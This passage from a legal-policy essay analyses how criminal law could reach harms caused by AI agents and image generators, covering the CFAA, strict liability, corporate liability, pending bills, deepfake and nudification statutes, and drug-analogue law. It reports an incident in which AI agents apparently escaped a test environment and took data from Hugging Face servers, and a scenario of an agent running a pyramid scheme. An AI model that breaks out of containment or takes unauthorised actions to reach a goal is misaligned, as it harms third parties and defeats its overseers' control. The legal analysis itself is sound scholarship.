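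| Recklessly causing damage, in the provision that uses that standard | Perhaps OpenAI, but the same provision also requires intentional access |

Morris intended his worm to enter other people's machines and misjudged only how fast it would spread, whereas the OpenAI employees apparently wanted their system to solve a problem inside a closed environment. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute.

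Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, argues that the first company could say it did not know its models could do this, but that no company can say so after several incidents. Repeated incidents do show that a company was aware of a risk, but they do not establish that it intended to enter a particular computer. A firm that expects one test in a thousand to go wrong does not know that today's test will. Repeated incidents therefore matter mostly for offenses that require only recklessness, and the CFAA requires more than that for access.

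If recklessness were enough for the offense, the evidence would concern choices that people made. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. Testers often need to remove a model's restraints to learn what it can do, so the statement is less damning than it sounds. A jury would also have to consider how well OpenAI had sealed the environment and how quickly anyone noticed the escape. In comments to Tucker, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, drew a comparison to an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked.

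The official response has been mostly regulatory. California's attorney general opened an inquiry into OpenAI on September 30, but Mills (2026) reported two weeks later that no criminal charges had followed (*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). A June 2026 presidential order told the Justice Department to prioritize cases in which people use AI agents to access data unlawfully, which does not describe an agent that nobody directed at the target. In the House, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*), and a separate bill would set security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). OpenAI also faces a civil suit over the attacks, and Anthropic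 has called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

### Strict liability and guardrail offenses

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) analyzes a gap in English law that could arise when AI agents plan crimes and hire people through online job platforms to carry out the physical steps. One person might rent a van and another buy fertilizer, each without knowing what the other is doing. English law treats someone who unknowingly performs part of a crime as an innocent agent and convicts whoever directed them, so there may be nobody to convict if an AI gave the directions.

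Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired helper would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of the twenty results, he finds one clear conviction, ten that depend on what the person knew or intended, and nine with no liability. These figures exaggerate the gap in liability, because five of the nine belong to the AI agent, which the law cannot convict in any scenario. The count also gives rare and common situations the same weight. It is more useful to ask whether each scenario leaves a guilty person to charge. A user who orders a crime is already guilty, and identifying an unknown user is a task for investigators. The remaining gap is the scenario in which a user gives a lawful instruction, such as "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme.

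Krook would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That standard is closer to negligence, since it depends on what an ordinary user would have known. Strict liability without that limit would punish people for events they could prevent only by never using an agent. Krook compares the agent to a dangerous animal that escapes its keeper and borrows from Britain's Animals Act 1971, but that act provides only for damages. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 creates a crime that requires no proof of fault, but in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man whose dog attacked police officers after they had forced their way into his home. It held that the owner must at least have contributed to the situation by some act or omission.

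Strict liability makes more sense for developers, who can test, restrict and shut down their systems. Krook proposes it for systemic risks, by analogy with chemical plants that pollute rivers. But a chemical company usually knows which substances it holds and how to contain them, while Krook concedes that users can still get around AI safeguards after twenty years of research. Legislators can impose strict liability in plain words, as Minnesota did in a ban directed at deepfakes, but American courts have mainly accepted it for offenses with light penalties. In *United States v. Park* (1975), a supermarket chain's president was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without proof that he knew his staff had failed to fix the problem.

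Krook also suggests an offense of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails, the restrictions that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Whether a person knew he was bypassing a restriction is a definite fact, which helps against a vagueness challenge. But the company decides what its system refuses, so a private firm would define the crime, as in *Drew*. A novelist who knowingly bypassed a restriction to get a chatbot to write a convincing poisoner would be guilty. Adding "with intent to commit an offense" would exclude the novelist and would let police act before a planned crime happens. The offense would not cover the pyramid scheme, because that user bypassed no restriction.

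### Reading human fault from the machine

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method of proof instead of a new offense. They would use three observable features of an AI system as evidence, with its pursuit of goals standing in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. A causal diagram then connects these features to the developer, the company that adapted the system, the deployer and the user. They expressly reject legal personhood for AI and want courts to examine the human choices behind the system.

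The safety design is useful evidence in a criminal trial because people decided on it and probably discussed it in writing. The other two features prove less. The agents' pursuit of information on Hugging Face's servers shows what they were trying to achieve, but not that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in. Purposeful behavior by software is not enough to convict a person of a crime that requires intent. Mukherjee and Chang's five worked examples come from injury law, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, and none is a criminal prosecution. In a criminal case, their method could help organize evidence of recklessness, but it cannot replace proof of the defendant's state of mind.

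Laura Sheppard, a criminal defense specialist in California, would go further. Her *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (2026) discusses a mass shooting at Florida State University. The gunman had asked ChatGPT beforehand about ammunition and the busiest time at the student union, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation. Sheppard expects accomplice law to fail, citing *People v. Lauria* (1967), in which a California court refused to hold the owner of a telephone answering service guilty of conspiracy merely because he knew that some clients were prostitutes. She suggests allowing prosecution based on the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has clear notice of a crime and helps anyway, but she leaves open whom the state would punish and how. If the state punished the developer, it would convict a company for a mental state that none of its employees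 had, which amounts to strict liability.

### Punishing the failure to take precautions

A legislature can punish people for failing to control an AI agent, regardless of what anyone intended it to do. Italy's Law No. 132 of 2025 directs the government to create offenses of this kind. They are to cover failures to adopt or update safety measures in producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems, where the omission causes a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security. Prosecutors would have to prove intent or negligence. The government must also clarify who is responsible, taking into account how much control the person actually had over the system. The mandate creates no offenses itself and leaves the definition of "safety measures" to the implementing decree.

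That definition decides whether the offense is clear. If it refers to identified technical standards, a developer can check them before release. If it means whatever measures a court later considers adequate, the offense is vague in the same way as a crime of "unsafe" AI, and requiring negligence does even less to fix that than requiring knowledge. Requiring concrete danger excludes paperwork failures, but it also excludes much of the 2026 conduct. Taking data from Hugging Face was serious, but it probably endangered nobody's life or safety.

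A version based on the wrongful act itself could follow Britain's Bribery Act 2010, which makes a company guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version could punish a company whose AI agent does something that would be a crime if an employee did it, with a defense for reasonable precautions. This would write Ohm's substitution into law. It would work well for computer break-ins, because an employee who used stolen credentials would know he had no permission. Fraud would be a poor fit because it depends on whether the speaker believed what he said, and a court would have to invent the hypothetical employee's beliefs.

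### The company as defendant

American federal law has held companies criminally liable for their employees' crimes since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Just Security expects companies to face this kind of liability for their AI agents as well. An agent that steals data to finish a company's test seems to meet both conditions. But the rule attributes an employee's crime to the company, and here no employee committed one. The Ninth Circuit's view in the Perplexity case that an AI assistant is "a tool, not a person" makes that attribution even harder.

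Combining what different employees knew can help prove that a firm acted recklessly or knowingly. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit approved a jury instruction that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. In the heart-scan case, the engineer knew that one errand in a thousand ended in a break-in, and the sales staff knew that customers ran a million errands a month. Even if nobody multiplied the two numbers, a jury could treat the firm as knowing both. Other courts have been wary of this approach, especially for crimes that require intent, so a drafter who wants it should put it in the statute.

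Krook prefers an Australian theory called systems intentionality, under which a company's policies and procedures reveal its state of mind. He relies on *Productivity Partners v. ACCC* (2024), a civil case in which a college had removed checks that kept unsuitable students from being enrolled. The theory fits cases in which a company deliberately switches off safeguards or sells a product despite a known failure rate. Australia's federal criminal code already lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offense. "Poor safety culture" alone would be too vague to define an American offense, but a jury could consider evidence of it when deciding whether a company consciously ignored a defined risk.

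### Two bills in Congress

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to Mills, an operator would be liable for "knowingly" running an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss. According to 葉, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause it. Everyone who starts an agent knows that he is running it, so liability under Mills's version depends wholly on "recklessly". Recklessness means awareness of a risk, which the law has no way to find in software. 葉's version would excuse an operator who saw only a chance of damage. "Whoever operates an AI agent and is reckless about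 whether it will enter a computer without authorization" would avoid both problems by requiring recklessness of a person.

Developers would be liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. "Reason to know" is a negligence standard, so it could cover a firm that never tested its agent. After the 2026 disclosures, nearly every leading developer has reason to know what its agents can do, so the main dispute would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said that executives could face prison, which makes the uncertainty of "reasonable" harder to defend than it would be in a bill that only imposed fines. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

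Hawley's GUARD Act, on chatbots and minors, has advanced further. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, and it reached the full Senate's calendar in May. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The bill would require age checks, ban AI companions for minors and create two crimes, both of which the committee rewrote. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both the original and the rewritten text.

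| | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Designing, developing or making available a chatbot | Making a chatbot publicly available |
| Mental element | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| Sexual content | The chatbot "poses a risk of soliciting, encouraging, or inducing minors" | The chatbot engages minors in such conduct, or describes, simulates or supplies it to them |
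| Self-harm and violence | The chatbot "encourages, promotes, or coerces" it, whatever the user's age | The chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit it |
| Maximum fine per offense | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The revised crimes are much narrower, although the mental element stayed the same. Under the first draft's sexual-content offense, "knowing" excluded almost nobody, because any competent developer knows that its chatbot poses some risk of sexual talk with minors. The revised text requires knowledge or reckless disregard of the fact that the chatbot actually engages in such talk. Removing "design" and "develop" also protects a researcher who builds such a chatbot in a closed laboratory.

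A developer whose chatbot has done this once in a million conversations could argue that it does not generally "solicit" minors. Solicitation also ordinarily requires an intent that the other person commit the act, and a defendant could argue that a program has no such intent. The wording "produces output urging a minor to" would avoid that dispute. The bill also does not say what counts as a single "offense" when fines are calculated. If making a chatbot available is a single act, the maximum fine is $250,000, a trivial amount for a large company. If each affected minor counts separately, the maximum for a thousand minors is $250 million.

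## Deepfake offenses and the free-speech limits on wording

Drafting gets harder when the forbidden act is publishing something. A ban on releasing a dangerous AI agent mainly has to be clear, but a ban on publishing a fake video must also stay within the First Amendment's limits on how much speech a law can forbid. Even a perfectly clear law can be struck down for exceeding those limits.

Courts also tolerate less vagueness in laws that restrict speech, because people who are unsure what a law prohibits tend to keep quiet. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. The Supreme Court held these provisions unconstitutional in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) without deciding whether they were void for vagueness. The Court still counted their ambiguity against them, because they restricted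 speech based on its content and carried up to two years in prison.

A clear law can still be overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the speech it may legitimately forbid. "Whoever posts a picture of a naked person commits a crime" is clear, but it covers pictures in medical textbooks and photographs of Michelangelo's *David* as well as nude photographs a man posts of his former wife for revenge. Defendants can usually challenge only a law's effect on themselves, but overbreadth is an exception. The man could win by showing how much protected speech the law forbids, and the state could then prosecute nobody under it until a court or the legislature narrowed it. Because this remedy is drastic, judges require a good deal of proof. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to determine everything a law covers and then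 weigh its unconstitutional applications against the rest.

A deepfake does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. The defendant, a California water board member, had falsely claimed at a public meeting to have received the Medal of Honor. The justices in the majority contrasted the law with those on fraud and perjury, where the lie does definite damage. Congress's replacement covers only people who lie about medals to get money, property or some other tangible benefit. When a law singles out speech for its content and no exception applies, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

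The first substantial litigation over AI statutes concerned synthetic images, partly because legislatures acted on them early and partly because speech laws are easier to challenge before they are enforced. Courts let a speaker sue once there is a credible threat of enforcement, so a parodist or a social-media company can challenge a deepfake law within days of its enactment. A company worried about a vague offense on AI agents may have trouble suing before anyone enforces it.

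### Virtual child pornography, twice

In the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996, Congress addressed computer-made images by extending the ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Another clause covered material promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor engaging in such conduct. A first offense carried a sentence of up to 15 years in prison.

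In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down two clauses of the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 as overbroad. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that the Court had let states ban child pornography, even when it was not obscene, because making it abuses a child, whereas no child is abused when an image is made with a computer or a young-looking adult. He thought the ban on any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct could reach film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*. The government argued that virtual images might encourage abusers and that, as computers improved, prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real. Kennedy answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

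Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but took the second argument more seriously. The government had not shown that any defendant had escaped conviction by claiming that real pictures were computer-made. Thomas thought a narrow ban on virtual images might be valid if that began to happen. Image generators have made that scenario much more plausible, but no majority of the Court has adopted his view.

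The Court did not rule on a third clause, which covered innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual, because no one had challenged it. Kennedy remarked that these pictures affect the interests of real children. Most deepfake laws now also depend on harm to an identifiable person.

Congress's second attempt, the PROTECT Act of 2003, was narrower in several ways. It replaced "appears to be" with computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, excluded drawings and cartoons from that definition, and gave defendants a defense if they proved that no real child was involved. It replaced "conveys the impression" with an offense of offering or seeking child pornography, which the Court upheld in *United States v. Williams* (2008). The majority rejected the vagueness claim and held that the offense was not overbroad, because the First Amendment does not protect an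 offer to supply something illegal. The act also created the obscenity offense at issue in *Anderegg*.

### One parody, two states

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted an AI-generated video in which Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to say things she never said. He labeled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without that label. Kohls later challenged election-deepfake laws in two states.

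California's AB 2839 allowed candidates, election officials and people who received a deceptive election message to sue whoever distributed it, but carried no criminal penalty. It covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if the distributor knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The content also had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects", or to have one of a few similar effects. The law allowed satire only with a label in type at least as large as the largest other text on screen.

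In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 despite its knowledge requirement, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law covered harm to a candidate's electoral prospects, which goes well beyond the injuries that defamation law recognizes, since all effective criticism of a candidate causes such harm. The required label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video, and the state could have answered false videos with true information. In August 2025 Mendez issued a final ruling against the law on free-speech grounds. He also held that a companion law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

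Minnesota's 2023 election deepfake law makes a first offense a crime punishable by up to 90 days in jail, and a candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the main provisions. The law applies to a person who disseminates a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person shown, and "with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". The person must know, or "reasonably should know", that the item is a deepfake, and it must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct. A 2024 amendment changed the periods covered and the penalties.

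In *Kohls v. Ellison* (February 2026), the Eighth Circuit left this law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional. The judges held that Kohls lacked standing because a labeled parody does not meet the definition, so the law did not threaten him. His co-plaintiff, state legislator Mary Franson, had standing because she had reposted the video without a label. But she had waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction, and she had voted for the law.

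The standing ruling protects labeled parody less than it seems to. Southeastern Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group that asked to file a brief supporting rehearing, objected that the court had narrowed a state law at the standing stage to avoid a constitutional conflict. The objection has some merit because the Eighth Circuit's reading does not bind Minnesota's courts. A county prosecutor could still charge someone for a labeled parody and ask a state judge to reject that reading. A sentence in the statute excluding labeled parody would prevent this.

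X Corp., Elon Musk's social-media company, sued over the same Minnesota law in April 2025 (Karnowski, 2025, *Elon Musk defends political deepfakes on X in latest free speech battle*). According to *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* (AI for Lawyers), the company also pleads vagueness, objecting to terms such as "materially deceptive" and "intent to influence an election". The first phrase is California's and does not appear in the provisions that the Eighth Circuit quoted. The second is close to Minnesota's wording, but it is more broad than vague, since nearly everyone who publishes a political message shortly before an election hopes to influence the result. As of December 2026, the suit appears not to have produced a ruling on the merits. In Montana, a 2026 injunction halted the state's election-deepfake law.

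Minnesota's surviving law is in some ways worse drafted than the California law that failed. It does not require a likely harm, which California's law did, however loosely it described that harm. It also allows conviction of someone who honestly believed a video was real but should have known better, whereas California's law required at least reckless disregard for the truth. The requirement that the depicted person did not consent does little to narrow the offense, because few politicians consent to parody. The Minnesota law's best feature is its realism test, which excludes labeled satire without specifying how large the label must be.

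### Minnesota's nudification ban

In early 2026, Minnesota legislators heard from three women whose longtime friend had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them and dozens of others into pornography. They also received an estimate that a new AI tool on a prominent social-media site had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in its first 11 days. They passed a ban on the tools with one dissenting vote, and it took effect on August 1, 2026.

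The ban, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Its main parts are these:

- **Forbidden acts.** Whoever owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise or promote a service that does these things.
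- **Nudify.** This means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable individual did not show. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe that the part belongs to that individual.
- **Exemption.** The ban does not apply if the service requires the user's "technical skill", defined as the substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment.
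- **Private lawsuits.** The person shown can sue for up to three times the actual damages, punitive damages, an injunction and legal fees.
- **State penalty.** The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

The ban is civil, so nobody can go to prison under it. Hodsdon (2026), in *2026 Session Law Updates*, notes that the legislature created these remedies "instead of making it a crime". A separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), would make it a crime to nudify an image of another person.

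The text has no mental element and does not mention consent. Jeff Kosseff, a lawyer and author who specializes in online speech, called it "basically strict liability" in an interview on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), since a provider can be liable even if it did not know of the use or had tried to stop it. If users ask an image generator a million times to undress someone and its filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts succeed and the maximum penalty is $500 million.

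xAI, the Musk company whose Grok Imagine tool makes and edits images, sued on July 27, claiming that the ban violates the First Amendment. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the state's answers to the company's objections.

| xAI's objection | The state's answer |
|---|---|
| The ban covers pictures with no nudity in them | The harm lies in showing a part that the person had chosen to cover in that picture |
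| It has no exception for political, artistic, scientific or medical value | The realism test excludes satire, and people can still make such pictures with tools that take skill |
| It covers pictures of consenting adults | They can take a nude photograph instead |
| It makes careful companies liable without fault | xAI can count the illegal uses of its tool and has not stopped them |
| Laws against publishing such pictures would restrict less speech | The injury happens when the tool makes the picture, and more than half of victims do not know who did it |

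Some of these disputes come from particular drafting choices. For "intimate part", the legislature borrowed the definition in its sexual assault law, which includes the groin, the inner thigh and the breast of any human being. That definition makes sense for touching, but in a law about pictures it can cover a picture of a clothed man that a program has altered to show him in swimming trunks. The state's lawyers accepted this when they defended applying the ban to a fully dressed person shown in a Speedo. Many intimate-image laws cover only exposed genitals, buttocks and female nipples, and a definition like that would have avoided the argument.

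The state's answer on satire is weaker than it looks. The ban's realism test depends on whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the person, whereas the election law's test depends on whether they would believe that the event happened. In a picture of a shirtless senator in a boxing ring, the chest may look like his even if everyone knows that he never boxed. The state also argues that a satirist can use Photoshop, but image editors increasingly include generators that work from a typed request, so the exemption for technical skill will cover less as these tools improve.

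The state's most important argument is that the First Amendment does not protect xAI here. The state's lawyers describe Grok Imagine as a tool whose users do the speaking, and cite rulings that treated code for 3D-printed guns and for unlocking copy-protected DVDs as functional. They add that xAI cannot speak for users who want nudified pictures, because it forbids those pictures and has sued people who made them. If courts accept this view, legislatures will have much more freedom to write tool offenses for image generators. But the ban forbids a tool only from producing pictures that show particular things, so a judge has to look at what a picture shows to know whether anyone broke the law.

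xAI's challenge to Minnesota's AI nudification ban has not produced a ruling on the merits. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill and had not shown irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The U.S. Justice Department had by then filed in support of the company (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). Frank also declined to suspend the ban during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota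 AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

The Eighth Circuit then did so itself on October 2, granting xAI an injunction that puts the ban on hold while the appeal proceeds, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). Judges decide such requests partly by asking whether the challenger is likely to succeed, so the order may well reflect doubts about the ban. It could also mean only that the judges saw less delay by xAI than Frank did. Eight months earlier the same court had held a sixteen-month delay against Franson, but xAI had waited less than three months. The ban appears to be still on hold as of December 2026. It had some effect while it lasted, since Grok had already changed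 in Minnesota before the September ruling, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

### How much fault speech laws require

The lack of a mental element may be the ban's biggest problem. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some telling her to die. The state had convicted him of stalking by showing that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, regardless of what he thought, and he was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

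The justices ruled for him, seven to two. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the First Amendment does not protect true threats. But speakers who fear that a jury will misread them may hold back lawful words, so the prosecution has to prove that the defendant was at least reckless about whether others would take his messages as threats of violence.

*Counterman* concerned threats, and it is uncertain whether courts will apply it to deepfakes, but its reasoning fits them. A man may share a fake video believing it is real, or post an intimate picture of his girlfriend believing she agreed. If ordinary carelessness about either fact is a crime, careful people will share less. Drafters should therefore require at least recklessness about each fact that makes the publication wrongful, as Australia's offense does for consent. Minnesota's "reasonably should know" standard falls short of that. It raises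 a further problem for deepfakes of politicians, because since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) public officials have had to prove knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard even to win damages for defamation.

*Sullivan* was a civil case, so calling a penalty civil does not take it outside the First Amendment. The label still matters, though, because the Court, as Kagan noted, allows private people to recover some damages for negligent defamation. A legislature could probably let the victim of a nude deepfake sue on a similar basis.

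A criminal version of Minnesota's ban could raise the problem the Supreme Court identified in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for having obscene books in their shops, whether or not they knew what was in them. The Court struck the ordinance down because booksellers would then stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful ones too. An AI company that faces prosecution for any nudified picture might similarly refuse to edit photographs of people at all. The comparison is imperfect because a company can filter requests automatically, while a bookseller had to read the books. That difference supports a duty to filter more than it supports liability without fault. Britain's defense of taking all reasonable steps comes closer to such a duty.

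### The TAKE IT DOWN Act in use

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act is the most carefully limited of the recent criminal laws. Besides knowing publication without consent and the realism required of a forgery, the offense for pictures of adults has these elements:

- The person had not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially what the picture shows.
- The subject of the picture is not a matter of public concern.
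- The defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor, for whom the law requires an intent to humiliate, harass or sexually exploit. The public-concern element protects most of what a satire exception would protect, but it is hard to apply in borderline cases. A nude forgery of a president might be an insult, a comment on vanity, or both, and a jury would have to decide which after the event. The provision allowing conviction for harm without intent could also be challenged under *Counterman*. Courts could reduce that risk by reading "knowingly" to cover the lack of consent, as *Ruan* suggests they would.

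An Ohio man pleaded guilty in 2026 to charges that included publishing digital forgeries, in what the Justice Department called the first conviction under the act. Because he pleaded guilty, the act's wording went untested. He also faced other serious charges over sexual images of children, which made him a poor candidate to bring a free-speech challenge. No court appears to have ruled on whether the criminal provisions are constitutional. Civil-liberties groups have mostly criticized a different part of the act, which requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.

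### What has survived

The best evidence on wording comes from older laws against publishing real intimate images without consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's supreme court upheld one such criminal statute in the case of a man who had used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video of her. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that the statute passed. Minnesota's lawyers cite the case as holding that such images have no First Amendment protection, but the actual holding is more useful to a drafter because it depended on how narrow the statute was. The top courts of Vermont, Illinois and Indiana have upheld similar laws.

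| Law | Penalty | State of mind about the key facts | Consent | Satire | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, real intimate images | Criminal | Knew or should have known there was no consent | Lack of it required | Rarely arises | Upheld under the First Amendment |
| California, election deepfakes | Civil | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Irrelevant | Allowed with a large label | Struck down under the First Amendment |
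| Minnesota, election deepfakes | Criminal | Knew or should have known it was fake | Lack of it required | Outside the definition if labeled, on the Eighth Circuit's reading | Left in force on standing and delay |
| Minnesota, nudification tools | Civil | None | Irrelevant | No exception | On hold, with no reasons given |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Criminal | Knowing publication | Lack of it required | Matters of public concern excluded | None on its validity |

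Courts have tended to uphold laws that protect an identifiable person from a sexual picture published without consent, and to rule against laws that protect voters from false impressions. An offense is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it also covers only realistic depictions, requires recklessness, and excludes matters of public concern. Labeling requirements have fared badly in court where the label was so large that it drowned out the message, but a modest one might fare better. When Judge Mendez first blocked the rest of California's law, he left in place its requirement of a spoken notice in audio recordings.

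The evidence is limited. The decisions upholding intimate-image laws concerned real photographs and predate *Counterman*, so the "should have known" wording that Minnesota's court accepted may no longer be constitutional. Among the AI laws, only California's has received a full ruling on the merits from the courts described here, and that ruling came from a single trial judge. None of these challenges to AI laws has led a court to hold a statute void for vagueness. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the Eighth Circuit may use xAI's appeal to settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable. But the order under appeal concerns delay and irreparable harm, so the court could rule on those grounds without reaching that question.

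## Keeping an offense current after it is enacted

Legislatures have several ways to keep a criminal offense current as technology changes without passing a new law, each with its own constitutional limit. Drug law has the longest record of using them, because chemists learned to invent drugs faster than Congress could ban them.

### Whatever is "substantially similar"

The federal Controlled Substances Act lists drugs in five schedules, and Schedule I drugs carry the heaviest penalties. A chemist could once escape the act by altering a listed molecule slightly while keeping its effect. Congress responded with the Analogue Act of 1986. If a seller intends people to consume an unlisted substance, the act treats it as a Schedule I drug when it is an "analogue" of a listed one. The definition has three parts:

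- The chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
- The effect on the nervous system is substantially similar to that of such a drug, or greater.
- The seller claims or intends that the substance has such an effect.

Congress joined the three parts of the analogue definition with "or", but most courts require a similar chemical structure plus one of the other two. Babcock (1992) explained why in *United States v. Forbes*. If a similar structure were not required, concentrated caffeine would be an analogue because of its effect, and so would powdered sugar that a swindler passed off as cocaine.

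Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He argued that he had not known the law covered them. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing that the seller knew the drug was controlled, even if he did not know which drug it was. They can also prove it by showing that he knew the features that made the drug an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court added that requiring knowledge eases any vagueness in the statute.

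Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that are also used recreationally. Hydrocodone is a controlled substance and dextromethorphan is not, but few people could say which of the two is. A person who downloads an AI model by name may be just as unsure whether a statute covers it.

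*Forbes* is a rare case in which a court held the Analogue Act void for vagueness, as applied to the drug AET. The Upjohn company had marketed AET as an antidepressant in 1960, and two chemical suppliers still sold it to anyone. One government chemist testified that its structure was substantially similar to that of two listed hallucinogens, and another testified that it was not. Scientists could not agree even on a method for judging similarity. Prosecutors had once declined to charge Forbes because of this disagreement, and he had read the report explaining their decision. Judge Babcock relied partly on his view that the act required no knowledge of the similarity, a premise that no longer holds after *McFadden*.

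Courts have less sympathy for sellers who track the list of controlled substances closely. Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie sold herbs laced with a chemical called XLR-11 as potpourri, charging shops more than 90 times the price of real potpourri. A sales employee testified that the company kept changing chemicals as the government listed them, "staying one step ahead of legality". In *United States v. Galecki*, Collins (2023) rejected the vagueness claim of the two men, who had each received 20 years in prison. Under Collins's working test, two chemicals are similar enough if they share a significant core of structure and their remaining differences do not change the characteristics that matter.

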